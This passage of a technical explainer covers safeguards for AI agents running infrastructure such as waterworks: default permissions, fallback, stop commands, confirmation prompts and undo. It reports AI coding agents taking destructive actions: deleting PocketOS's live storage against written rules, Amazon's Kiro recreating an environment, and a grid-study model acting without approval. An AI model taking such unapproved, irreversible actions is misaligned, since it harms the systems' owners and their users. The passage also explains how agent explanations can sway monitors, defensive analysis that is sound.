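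The two companies disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no limits and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS's had the widest scope available, though he concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. The Daily WTF points out that even the narrowest token could do anything within one environment. A token confined to staging would therefore have protected the live data, but one created to manage the live system's web addresses could still have deleted the live storage.

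PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against destructive actions, but they did not prevent the deletion. Giving the agent its own identity would not have helped either, because Railway accepted the token from anyone who held it. The agent should have run in a workspace that contained only its own credentials. A waterworks could make the same mistake by running its assistant on a computer where an engineer has saved a password in a maintenance script.

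Railway now offers a connection for agents that keeps no tokens on disk. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the tokens soon expire. An agent that finds an old token in a file can still use it, and an agent with permission to change two projects can change the wrong one, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. He also notes that many of Railway's users now arrive through an agent, and that their experience varies much more than that of the engineers the company built the platform for.

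### Amazon's Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) system went down for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by GeekWire. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent had an operator's permissions and nobody else had to approve its work.

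Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

The press account and Amazon's reply are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have caused the outage. But the role only made the deletion possible, and if the Financial Times' sources are right, the agent chose it from everything the role allowed. An engineer may hold excessive permissions for years without harm because he never thinks of using them, while an agent using his role may soon try them. Amazon's explanation is therefore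 a strong argument for giving agents narrower rights than their users. Its statement doesn't specify which permission was too broad or how the engineer got it.

Afterwards, Amazon introduced a form of separation of duties by requiring peer review for access to live systems. How often its AI tools have contributed to outages remains in dispute. The company denied that a second event had affected AWS, then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Fortune (2026) later reported that internal documents prepared for a meeting had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before the meeting.

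### Permitted orders that are still wrong

The part-time operator who orders 15 mg/L of chlorine has signed in properly, has the right role and is on shift. The assistant has its own identity and a fresh token. Her order will pass every check if her permission lets operators change the chlorine setpoint without limiting the value.

Attaching the band to the permission blocks the value of 15 only if the engineer has set the band properly. If he widened it to 25 last week to disinfect a repaired pipe and forgot to narrow it, the 15 gets through.

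Even a value the operator intends can be wrong for the day. A setpoint of 0.5 mg/L may be enough when the source water is clean but too little after a storm has washed mud and bacteria into it. The plant needs software that compares the order with the current state of the water, because roles and permissions do not account for it.

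## Safe defaults, fallback and stopping

The engineer who widened the chlorine band to 25 mg/L forgot about it, and nothing in the software would change it back. A safe default is the setting or action that applies when nobody chooses one, picked so that inattention does little harm. If the wider band had expired after 24 hours unless he renewed it, his lapse would have mattered much less.

Saltzer and Schroeder, whose 1975 paper set out least privilege, also listed "fail-safe defaults" among their design principles and credited E. Glaser with suggesting the idea in 1965. A person or program should have no access until someone grants it. If an engineer forgets to grant a permission, whoever needs it will complain and the engineer can fix it the same day. When access is allowed by default, people may not notice that the engineer forgot to forbid something, because everything still works normally.

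This argument assumes that people use the permission often. An operator who has to open a flood gate once in ten years would discover a missing permission only during the flood, so someone should test rarely used permissions on an ordinary day.

### Settings at installation

Some owners never change the manufacturer's settings on a new controller. In November 2023, hackers affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps got into programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at water facilities in several US states and put a political message on the screens. CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* reports that the devices, made by the Israeli company Unitronics, were reachable from the internet and still had the default password. According to CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), attackers found such devices by probing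 for the network port associated with them.

The default Unitronics password had four digits and was posted on public forums, according to CISA's *How Manufacturers Can Protect Customers by Eliminating Default Passwords* (2023). We can't tell from the intrusions what share of owners had kept it, but CISA cites "years of evidence" that asking thousands of customers to change their passwords is not enough. It suggests that manufacturers instead give each unit a different setup password, use a temporary password that stops working after setup, or require someone to be physically at the device for the first setup. These measures would also keep out a curious clerk or an AI agent that tries a password it found in a manual. In December 2023, Unitronics released software that requires users to change the default password, but it protects only the plants that install it.

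Britain bans such passwords, but only on consumer products. *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023) regulations require each password to be unique to the product or chosen by the user. According to the government's guidance, *Regulations*, they have applied since 29 April 2024, and the Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces them. They do not cover a PLC sold to a waterworks. They also exempt the keys that programs use to sign in to one another, which an AI assistant would usually use to connect.

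The European Union (2024) goes further in its Cyber Resilience Act, which also covers industrial devices. Manufacturers must sell networked products with "a secure by default configuration" and a way to reset them to their original state. They can agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product, which might exempt some of the custom software in control rooms. The act applies in full from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, but products that reach the market before December 2027 are exempt from the design rules, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* from Ireland's NCSC. Industrial controllers often run for decades, so default passwords will remain in use for a long time.

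The US federal approach relies mostly on persuasion. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* invites software companies to show progress, for example by publishing how many of their products still have default passwords. CISA counted 68 signatories at the pledge's launch and later more than 250. A company can sign without having removed any default passwords, so these figures don't show how many companies have done so.

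All of these rules are about keeping intruders out. An assistant with a strong, unique password may still have permission to set the chlorine to any value, so the company that supplies the connection between the assistant and the plant also has to choose safe default permissions.

| Setting | Starting value | Cost if nobody ever changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | The plant sends out copies of its readings | Answers may be a few minutes old |
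| Changing anything | Not allowed | Operators make changes at the plant's own screen |
| Range, once someone allows changes | Chlorine only, from 1 to 2 mg/L | Operators make other changes at the plant's own screen |
| Largest single change | 0.2 mg/L | Big adjustments take several steps |
| Length of the permission | Until the end of the shift | Someone has to renew it the next day |

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend the arrangement in the first row, in which the plant pushes data out and the AI has no permanent access to the plant. Every arrangement in the table sacrifices some convenience, but none of these sacrifices would harm anyone who drinks the water.

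A read-only default is weakest when someone first allows changes. If the quickest button is "allow everything", a hurried installer will probably press it, and the read-only setting will stop protecting the plant within minutes. PocketOS's database token had a similar problem, because the easiest way to create it gave too much access. The screen that grants permission therefore also needs a safe default, such as permission to change one setpoint for one shift.

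### Blank fields and vague orders

In May 2024, UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, lost a large part of its computing because one parameter had been left empty. Google's staff left it empty in early 2023 when they used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for the fund, according to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024). The tool filled in a fixed term of one year, a default that was unknown at the time, and Google's system deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper got no warning because the system sent warnings only for deletions that a customer had requested.

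iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted* reported that the outage had lasted a week by the time UniSuper and Google Cloud disclosed the deletion. TechSpot dates the fund's return to 15 May. Running the private cloud across two zones did not help because the deletion covered both. Backups in a separate Google storage service survived and, with another company's backup software, made the recovery much faster.

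Google writes that its staff had followed its internal control protocols, so more training would probably not have prevented the deletion of UniSuper's private cloud. Google had replaced the tool with an automated process in late 2023, months before the deletion, but the term the old tool had assigned to UniSuper still applied. Google says that nothing similar had happened before, and it later checked all its other private clouds by hand.

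If the default had been "no end date", leaving the field blank would at worst have meant paying for a cloud that nobody used. An expiry date is a good default only if whatever happens on that date is safe. The plant returns to its normal limits when the engineer's wider chlorine band expires, whereas UniSuper's systems were deleted when its term expired.

A vague order in plain language, like a form with a blank field, leaves out a value the software needs. An operator who types "Bring the chlorine up a bit" makes clear what to change and in which direction, but not by how much. The software can guess the amount, refuse the order or ask the operator to specify.

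The assistant can guess the size of a change if an engineer has set the amount in advance, for example at 0.1 mg/L, and the assistant reports the new value, because a step that small is easy to reverse. A wrong guess about which pump the operator means or how long to keep data could do far more harm.

Refusing incomplete commands suits automatic scripts, which often run when nobody is there to answer a question. But people get round compulsory fields by typing anything the form will accept, and a language model can do something similar. If a command needs a number, the model may supply one that the operator never mentioned, so the value comes from a guess instead of a rule that an engineer can inspect. How readily models do this depends on their training, but the software can require the model to mark any value that did not come from the operator.

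Asking "To what level?" is best when the operator is present and knows the answer. If she is driving to another site, she may not reply for an hour, so the question needs a default. The safest default is to change nothing and let the question expire, because an answer that arrives an hour late may no longer suit the water conditions.

A sensible rule for the waterworks would be for the assistant to ask when someone is there to answer and otherwise refuse. It would guess only where the engineer has set the step.

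### When the AI fails or disappears

An AI controller can crash, lose its connection or keep producing plausible values that are slightly wrong. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, such as a minimum level of performance. They also want emergency procedures to cover how to bypass or replace the AI, and suggest asking suppliers whether a product can work without a constant cloud connection.

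Falling back is easiest if the AI changes only the setpoint, because the PLC can keep running the control loop without the AI. If software calculates the dose itself, as K-water's does, something else has to take over if it stops. A crude substitute is a fixed dose for each litre of water. At 2 mg per litre and 50,000 litres an hour, the pump would add 100 grams of chlorine an hour. That might be too much on some days and barely enough on others, but the water would still get disinfectant.

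The PLC also has to detect when the AI has stopped sending setpoints. A common method is to put a time limit on each setpoint. Suppose the AI renews its setpoint every five minutes and each one lasts for 15. Two missed renewals in a row have no effect, but if the third fails as well, the PLC returns to a standard value chosen by the engineer. The time limit also works if the AI program freezes. The standard value should be high enough for fairly bad conditions, because the AI may fail just after a storm, when 1.5 mg/L is too little.

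Changing from one controller to another can cause trouble of its own. A conventional controller typically sets the pump's speed by adding two terms, one proportional to the present error and one that accumulates past errors:

speed = K × error + accumulated term

Suppose the AI is holding the chlorine at 1.4 mg/L while the standby controller has a target of 1.5 mg/L. The standby controller is not yet controlling anything, but it registers the 0.1 mg/L shortfall and keeps adding to its accumulated term. If this adds one percentage point of pump speed each minute, its output will climb from 60% to 100% in 40 minutes. Anyone who switches to it then will send the pump straight to full speed.

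Engineers use "bumpless transfer" to keep the pump's speed from jumping when the standby controller takes over. Until then, the standby controller continually resets its accumulated term so that its output matches the pump's actual speed. If the pump is running at 60%, K is 50 percentage points per mg/L and the error is 0.1 mg/L, the proportional term is 50 × 0.1 = 5, so the controller sets the accumulated term to 55. Its output is then 60% at the switch.

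A smooth transfer also carries over the AI's mistakes. If the AI was running the pump much too fast, the conventional controller starts from that speed and slows the pump only gradually. If the mistaken setpoint of 15 mg/L is still in force, the conventional controller will use it, so the fallback must also restore the plant's own setpoint. A trip at 4 mg/L should stop the pump at once, without waiting for a smooth transfer.

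Google built a fallback into the AI system that cools its data centres. In 2016, the AI only recommended settings. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes a later version that controlled the cooling directly, supervised by human operators. Every five minutes, an AI in the cloud read thousands of sensors and chose the actions it predicted would use the least energy within safety limits. The local control system checked each action against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could switch off AI control at any time, and the cooling then returned smoothly to its older automatic rules. DeepMind also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, although this would save less energy. The savings still averaged about 30% after some months.

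AI control of cooling has spread beyond Google's own buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in trials at two commercial sites.

Google's fallback was comparatively easy to build because the older automation was already there and known to work. A plant designed around AI from the start may have no such system, and even a good fallback can deteriorate if nobody uses it. After the 2023 intrusions, the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, took its affected system offline and ran it by hand. Manual operation requires people who remember how to do it. Running the small waterworks without its AI for one day a month would test the fallback and keep the operator in practice.

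### Which state is safe?

A safe state is a condition in which the equipment can remain without endangering anyone. Stopping is not a safe state for much infrastructure, because the equipment prevents a harm that begins as soon as it stops. Servers overheat without their cooling pumps. When a town's water pumps stop, fire hydrants run dry and falling pressure can let dirty water seep into the pipes.

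At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but their fuel kept producing heat. Unit 1 had a cooling system called an isolation condenser. Its valves were designed to close if the circuit that detected burst pipes lost power, because closing was the safe response to a burst pipe. According to the Japanese government's investigation committee, the valves probably closed for this reason when the tsunami knocked out the power, shutting off cooling that the core badly needed.

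Engineers call a system "fail-operational" if it keeps working after a fault, perhaps at a reduced level. Airliners that land automatically in fog are built this way, since they cannot stop in mid-air. Fail-operational designs need backup components that can take over, such as a second pump with its own power supply, so they cost more than a switch that cuts the current. They are also harder to test, because each backup has to work with whatever is left after a fault.

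In a waterworks, the AI assistant can simply stop, because conventional control takes over. But when a safety trip stops the chlorine pump, the plant also needs a way to keep undisinfected water from reaching the town. If the plant has a tank with 400,000 litres of treated water and the town uses 50,000 litres an hour, it can close its inlet and safely stop treatment for eight hours. A bigger tank may therefore improve safety more than a smarter controller, though the operator still has to learn of the stop before the tank runs dry.

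Another common choice when an AI loses its connection is to leave everything as it is. This works for a valve that someone set correctly an hour ago, but a valve that is filling a tank will stay open until the tank overflows. Designers have to choose the safe state for each device and each kind of failure, and that state may change with the season or the time of day.

### The stop command

Machine designers distinguish several ways of stopping. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

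- **Category 0** cuts the power immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, suits a small dosing pump. A large water pump usually needs category 1, which brings the machine to a controlled stop before cutting power, because stopping it abruptly can send a pressure wave through the pipes and burst them. Category 2, which leaves the power on after a controlled stop, might suit a gate that needs its motor to hold it in place. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, requires them to be category 0 or 1, and resetting the button must not restart the machine.

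An AI agent is harder to stop because its work may continue in other systems after it is shut down. Suppose the operator asks the assistant to flush the north main at 10 p.m. and keep the chlorine at 1.8 mg/L until morning. The assistant immediately raises the chlorine setpoint, schedules two commands in the SCADA system, one to open a valve at 10 p.m. and one to restore 1.5 mg/L at 6 a.m., and asks a second agent to text the customers. At 9:50 p.m., a colleague learns that a repair crew is working on the main and shuts the assistant down. The SCADA system still opens the valve at 10 p.m., and the second agent still texts the customers.

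A proper stop would first cancel the credentials of the assistant and every agent working for it, so that none could start anything new. It would then remove the queued commands and end the delegated tasks. The SCADA system should also check permissions for queued commands when it executes them.

Cancelling every queued command also cancels the one that would have lowered the chlorine, so the setpoint stays at 1.8 mg/L. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised a related dilemma in withdrawing access from someone who is using it. Letting the person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off may cause severe disruption. The sputtering machine that paused with its gas still flowing had the same weakness. A time limit would solve the chlorine case, because if the PLC itself holds the 1.8 mg/L setpoint only until six, the level will come down whatever happens to the assistant.

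The stop command should bypass the AI model, which may misread a typed "stop it" or be the part that has failed. A button connected to the login server and the PLC does this. It needs a clear label, such as "Stop AI, keep plant running", because someone who sees a leak and presses a button marked only "Stop" will expect the pumps to stop. Anyone on shift should be able to press the button, since the worst result is usually a few hours of conventional control.

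Owners can test in advance whether a stop command works. Tsipursky (2026), in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes a drill for network operators. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a pending message to a supplier, and withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone then independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the delegated tasks ended, the credentials no longer work and the logs recorded it all. He makes the same case for water utilities in Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*.

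His broadband article is an opinion piece and reports no results from such a drill, but the drill is cheap and would catch the scheduled valve. A waterworks should also measure the chlorine the next morning.

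## Confirmation and undo

A stop command deals with orders that have already gone out. A confirmation step requires a second deliberate act before a command takes effect, which gives the operator a chance to catch a bad order sooner. It works much better for slips than for mistakes, because an operator who believes that 15 mg/L is normal will probably confirm it. Undo reverses a command after people have seen what it did. It can help with both slips and mistakes, but only where the effect is reversible.

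### Kinds of confirmation

The most common kind of confirmation is a dialog with "Yes" and "No" buttons. It takes only a second to answer, so people can easily do so without reading it. The click also doesn't show what the operator thinks she is approving.

Some cloud services make users type the name of a database before deleting it. Someone who wants to delete "billing-test" but has selected "billing-live" may notice the mistake while typing. Pasting the name defeats the check, and an AI agent can fill in the box instantly.

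For a setpoint, it is more useful to have the operator retype the number. If the software hides the first entry, an operator who wants 1.5 will get 15 only if she leaves out the decimal point both times. If she leaves it out once in 200 entries and the two errors are independent, both entries will be wrong in one of 40,000 orders. The errors won't be fully independent, because a sticky key on her phone could spoil both entries. But the software compares the numbers, so the check works even if she is barely paying attention.

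Power grids use a procedure called select-before-operate for remote switching. In DNP3, a protocol that many North American utilities use to communicate with substations, opening breaker 101 works like this:

1. The control centre sends a "select" message that identifies the output for breaker 101 and the action, "trip", which opens it.
2. The substation's controller checks that the output exists and supports the action. It then starts a timer and sends the same details back.
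3. The control centre compares the reply with its original message.
4. If the two match, it sends an "operate" message with identical details.
5. The controller opens the breaker only if this message matches the selection, directly follows it and arrives before the timer runs out.

Requiring a select message followed by a matching operate message protects against garbled messages. It also protects against a careless click if the operator's screen highlights the selected breaker and waits for a second click, since the operator can then notice that it is the wrong one. It doesn't if one click sends both messages. Nor does it stop an AI agent that has chosen the wrong breaker, because the agent will send two matching messages. DNP3 also has a "direct operate" command that skips the selection.

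In a read-back, the person who receives a spoken order repeats it, and the person who gave it confirms or corrects it. North American grid standards require this for spoken operating instructions. An AI assistant can do the same, but it should read back its interpretation of the order rather than the operator's words. If an operator types "stop it", meaning pump 3, and the assistant interprets "it" as pump 2, she can catch the mistake if the assistant replies "Stop pump 2?" but not if it replies "Stop it?"

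A second person who doesn't share the operator's mistaken belief can catch it by examining the order independently. Requiring a second person is a burden for a waterworks with one person on duty, so it makes sense only for a few orders a year, such as changes to the chlorine limits.

A forced delay can keep the "Yes" button inactive for a few seconds, or it can hold an accepted order for a while and display a "Cancel" button. Holding the order is probably more useful, because people often notice a slip just after making it. A waterworks can easily wait two minutes before changing its chlorine level, but that is too long for a grid operator who has to disconnect customers to prevent a collapse.

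### Why people stop reading prompts

Most forms of confirmation depend on attention, which declines when a prompt appears often and is almost always harmless. Researchers call this habituation and have studied it most thoroughly in web browser warnings about dangerous sites, which people can usually bypass.

In early laboratory studies, most participants clicked through warnings. In a 2006 experiment, 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through a warning without reading it, and only one of them could later describe its content. In a 2009 study of 100 people, 55% to 90% clicked through a warning on their bank's website, depending on the browser. But when other researchers repeated the 2009 study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, for example because they felt safe there.

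*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) avoided this problem by measuring how users responded to 25.4 million warnings during ordinary browsing in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013. Users clicked through 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites. For warnings about a site's security certificate, which is supposed to prove the site's identity, the rate was 33% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

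People therefore heed some warnings. The malware warnings were nearly always right, while many certificate warnings came from badly configured but harmless sites, so ignoring them was often reasonable. Chrome repeated its certificate warning on every visit, whereas Firefox could remember an exception. Akhawe and Felt suspect the repetition contributed to Chrome's higher rate, but they did not measure how often people returned to the same sites.

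Extra clicks seem to add little protection. Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning, and 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. In Chrome, people who clicked through a certificate warning decided faster than those who left. Of those who clicked through, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. People clicked fastest through warnings for the most common type of certificate error.

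Doctors who prescribe by computer face a similar stream of alerts about allergies, doses and drug interactions. The review *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined 157,483 alerts. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of them, and reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. A high override rate can therefore mean that the alerts are poor, that doctors have stopped reading them, or both.

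Brain imaging suggests that part of this decline is involuntary. In *Tuning out security warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues combined imaging with eye tracking and a field experiment. Fifteen volunteers rated the severity of 40 warnings while in a scanner, seeing each warning four times a day for five consecutive days. Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as the warnings were repeated and only partly recovered overnight. Their eyes also settled on fewer points per warning, about 9.1 on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth.

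In the field experiment, people heeded permission warnings much less often by the end of three weeks, but the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing. According to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), slight changes of this kind led people to heed warnings 20% more of the time. However, redesigning control-room prompts every day may confuse people in an emergency.

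Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* shows in three experiments that people who get used to ordinary notifications also pay less attention to security warnings, unless the two look or work differently. If a waterworks assistant uses the same box for "Your report is ready" and "Raise the chlorine to 15?", dismissing the first will train operators to dismiss the second.

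### Approving the actions of AI agents

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading, since most of the commands were probably harmless. To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the study changed the text of one ordinary prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

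The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to justify making the automatic checker its default. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

Habituation may explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but most testers missed the command even when they had seen few prompts. Prompts therefore need to make the danger easier to see as well as appear less often. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual actions. They may reject plans over taste as well as safety, but they evidently think about them. A waterworks assistant could likewise present one plan for flushing the north main, listing every valve and time, instead of asking about each valve separately.

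Experienced users tend to stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.)

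Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but the interruptions don't show how many bad actions went unnoticed. Monitoring also works better for code, which a programmer can usually restore, than for a breaker that an agent closes in a fraction of a second.

### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent the whole state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile after an employee answered "yes" to a confirmation prompt. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

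The night supervisor had decided to run an unannounced drill as the day shift took over. The day supervisor thought the drill was only for the departing staff and so was not in position to oversee it. At 8:05 a.m., the night supervisor phoned the warning officers, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the sentence "this is not a drill", which did not belong in the script.

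One officer later wrote that they had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", and had believed the threat was real. At 8:07, this officer chose the live missile alert from a menu that also contained test messages. When the software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", the officer was sure and clicked "yes".

The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so investigators could not fully assess this account. If the officer had instead picked the live alert by accident, the prompt would have done little more to prevent the mistake, because it used the same words for tests and real alerts and did not show the text about to be sent.

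A second officer would probably have stopped the alert, because the other officers had heard "exercise" and knew it was a drill. The final report, as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, found that the agency had not required a second officer to confirm missile alerts. The agency now requires two officers to validate every alert and every test. Because tests are included, most approvals will be for harmless messages, and the second officer may get used to agreeing.

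The staff learned of the error at 8:08, when the officer's own phone sounded the alert. They had no procedure for a false alert and took until 8:45 to send a correction through the same system. At 8:12 they cancelled the alert, which stopped further transmission but did not remove the message from phones or announce that there was no danger. They then called broadcasters and county agencies while calls from the public jammed their lines. They first told the public that the alert was false at 8:20, on social media, 13 minutes after the alert, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

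The staff did not meet until 8:27 to discuss sending a correction to people's phones, radios and televisions. At 8:30 they called the Federal Emergency Management Agency to check which category of message they could use, and once they got through, they settled the question in 45 seconds. An official then logged in and wrote the correction, which went out 14 minutes later. The agency has since prepared a correction template. A waterworks could likewise prepare one notice telling customers not to drink the water and another telling them when it is safe again.

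### Writing a better prompt

The evidence suggests asking operators for confirmation rarely, and only for orders that are consequential or hard to reverse. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would mean about 8 approvals per 1,000 actions. An AI model classified the actions, and nearly half came from software engineering, so the share at a waterworks may well be higher. But a waterworks agent has a short list of commands, so an engineer can decide in advance which ones need confirmation.

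A prompt should also show what the command would do and how far that differs from normal. This information has to be in the prompt itself because people may not open a separate explanation. In the browser study, people clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings.

A confirmation prompt should take its facts from plant data and the exact command, because the agent's summary may repeat its error. Suppose the operator wants to stop pump 3, which is leaking, but the agent selects pump 2. If the prompt reads "Stop the leaking pump?", the operator will agree. A prompt that the control software builds from the command and plant data would read "Stop pump 2? No fault reported", which gives the operator a reason to hesitate.

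Anthropic applied the same idea to its automatic checker. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it that a dangerous action is safe or already approved. In tests where the checker also saw the agent's messages and tool results, it was worse at catching agents that had exceeded their orders. People may be just as easy to persuade, though the tests didn't cover them.

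A bad prompt for the chlorine order might read:

> Are you sure you want to continue? [Yes] [No]

A more talkative version is arguably worse, because it describes what the operator meant to do:

> I'll adjust the chlorine to the level you asked for. Shall I go ahead? [Yes] [No]

A good prompt gives her something to compare with her intention:

> Raise residual chlorine from 1.5 to 15 mg/L?
>
> This is 10 times the present setting. In the past year, the setting has stayed between 1.2 and 2.0 mg/L.
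>
> The storage tank would pass 4 mg/L in about an hour and a half.
>
> [Keep 1.5] [Type the new value again]

If she doesn't answer, the setting stays at 1.5. The range from the past year may even help an operator who believes that 15 is normal, because she can see from the plant's own records that it isn't.

The estimate for the tank is simple to calculate. Suppose the tank holds 400,000 litres at 1.5 mg/L, and 50,000 litres an hour flow in at 15 mg/L and out to the town. If the water mixes well, the level after t hours is

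15 − 13.5 × e^(−t/8)

which reaches 4 mg/L after about 98 minutes. At a plant whose controller rejects anything above 3 mg/L, the order for 15 would fail without a prompt. The same layout would then serve for smaller errors, such as 2.5 typed for 1.5.

### An approval gate in a grid control room

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant for high-voltage grid control rooms that applies several of these rules. The assistant connects to a digital twin of the Greek transmission network, a software model that uses real measurements. Its language model can only propose calls to nine approved tools. Separate software checks each proposal and holds any call with side effects until the operator approves it.

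The approval is a single-use token tied to the user, the session, the tool and its exact inputs, so an approval to simulate the loss of one line can't authorise simulating the loss of another. By default the token expires after five minutes. The operator has to confirm through a separate prompt, so typing "yes" into the chat doesn't count.

The model refers to each result in its answers by a label such as F1, and the software inserts the value, unit and time from the calculation. If the model writes a number of its own, the software withholds the answer and displays a standard summary instead.

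Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks three times with each of four language models, 1,416 runs in all. With protective software in place, no action with side effects took place without approval. When one of the models ran without that software, it took such actions without approval in all 45 runs that should have required approval. The calculations supported every number in only 39.2% of its answers.

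Of the 1,416 runs, 180 tested the approval procedure. With no failures in n independent trials, the lowest success rate compatible with the data at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/n), or about 98.4% for n = 180. Many runs repeated the same tasks, so they were not fully independent. The better reason to trust the approval gate is that it is ordinary code, which engineers can inspect and the model cannot bypass.

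A script played the operator and approved the proposals, so the tests did not measure whether people approve the right things. In three runs of the main test series, the model proposed simulating the loss of one line when the task called for two. The gate correctly held the proposal for approval, but a hurried person could easily have approved it. In other runs, the model retrieved a real figure for the wrong question, such as a solar forecast when the user wanted wind, and a person could have seen the error by reading the label.

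The stakes were also low, because the three tools that needed approval ran a simulation or a forecast and none switched any equipment. Mylonas and colleagues plan to study, among other things, whether human operators notice figures from the wrong source.

### Undo

The designer Aza Raskin argued in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean an Undo* (2007) that software should let people act and then undo the action. Confirmation takes time on every order. At a site with 18,250 orders a year, a five-second prompt for each would take about 25 hours, nearly all of it on correct orders. Undo takes time only when something has gone wrong. People can also judge a result better than a prediction, so undo may help an operator who acted on a mistaken belief, once she learns of the mistake from an alarm or a complaint.

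The simplest form of undo is delayed deletion. The system hides the data at once but erases it only after, say, 30 days. PocketOS and UniSuper, which both lost live systems to unintended deletions, could have recovered much faster this way. The agent must not have permission to shorten the delay or erase the hidden copy, or one mistaken cleanup could delete the data permanently.

The system can save every earlier version of its settings, along with who changed them and when. But restoring a whole version can bring back an old error. If someone restores Monday's settings to correct Tuesday's mistake, the chlorine limit might return to the 25 mg/L that an engineer had set for a repair. It is safer to restore one setting at a time and show the operator what will change.

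A staged rollout applies a change to a few sites first and to the rest only if those sites stay healthy. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world without staging it. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had been affected. Many could not start properly to receive the fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1% of the machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed.

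Automatic rollback reverses a bad change even if nobody notices the error. Network engineers need it because a bad setting on a distant router can cut off their own connection to it. Juniper routers have a command that applies new settings but restores the old ones after ten minutes unless the engineer confirms the new ones. An engineer who has been locked out can't confirm them, so the old settings return and she can reconnect.

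A waterworks could apply a new chlorine setpoint for 30 minutes, then restore the old value unless the operator has seen the new reading and made the change permanent. If the operator raised the chlorine because of a storm, though, the software should alert someone before lowering it again.

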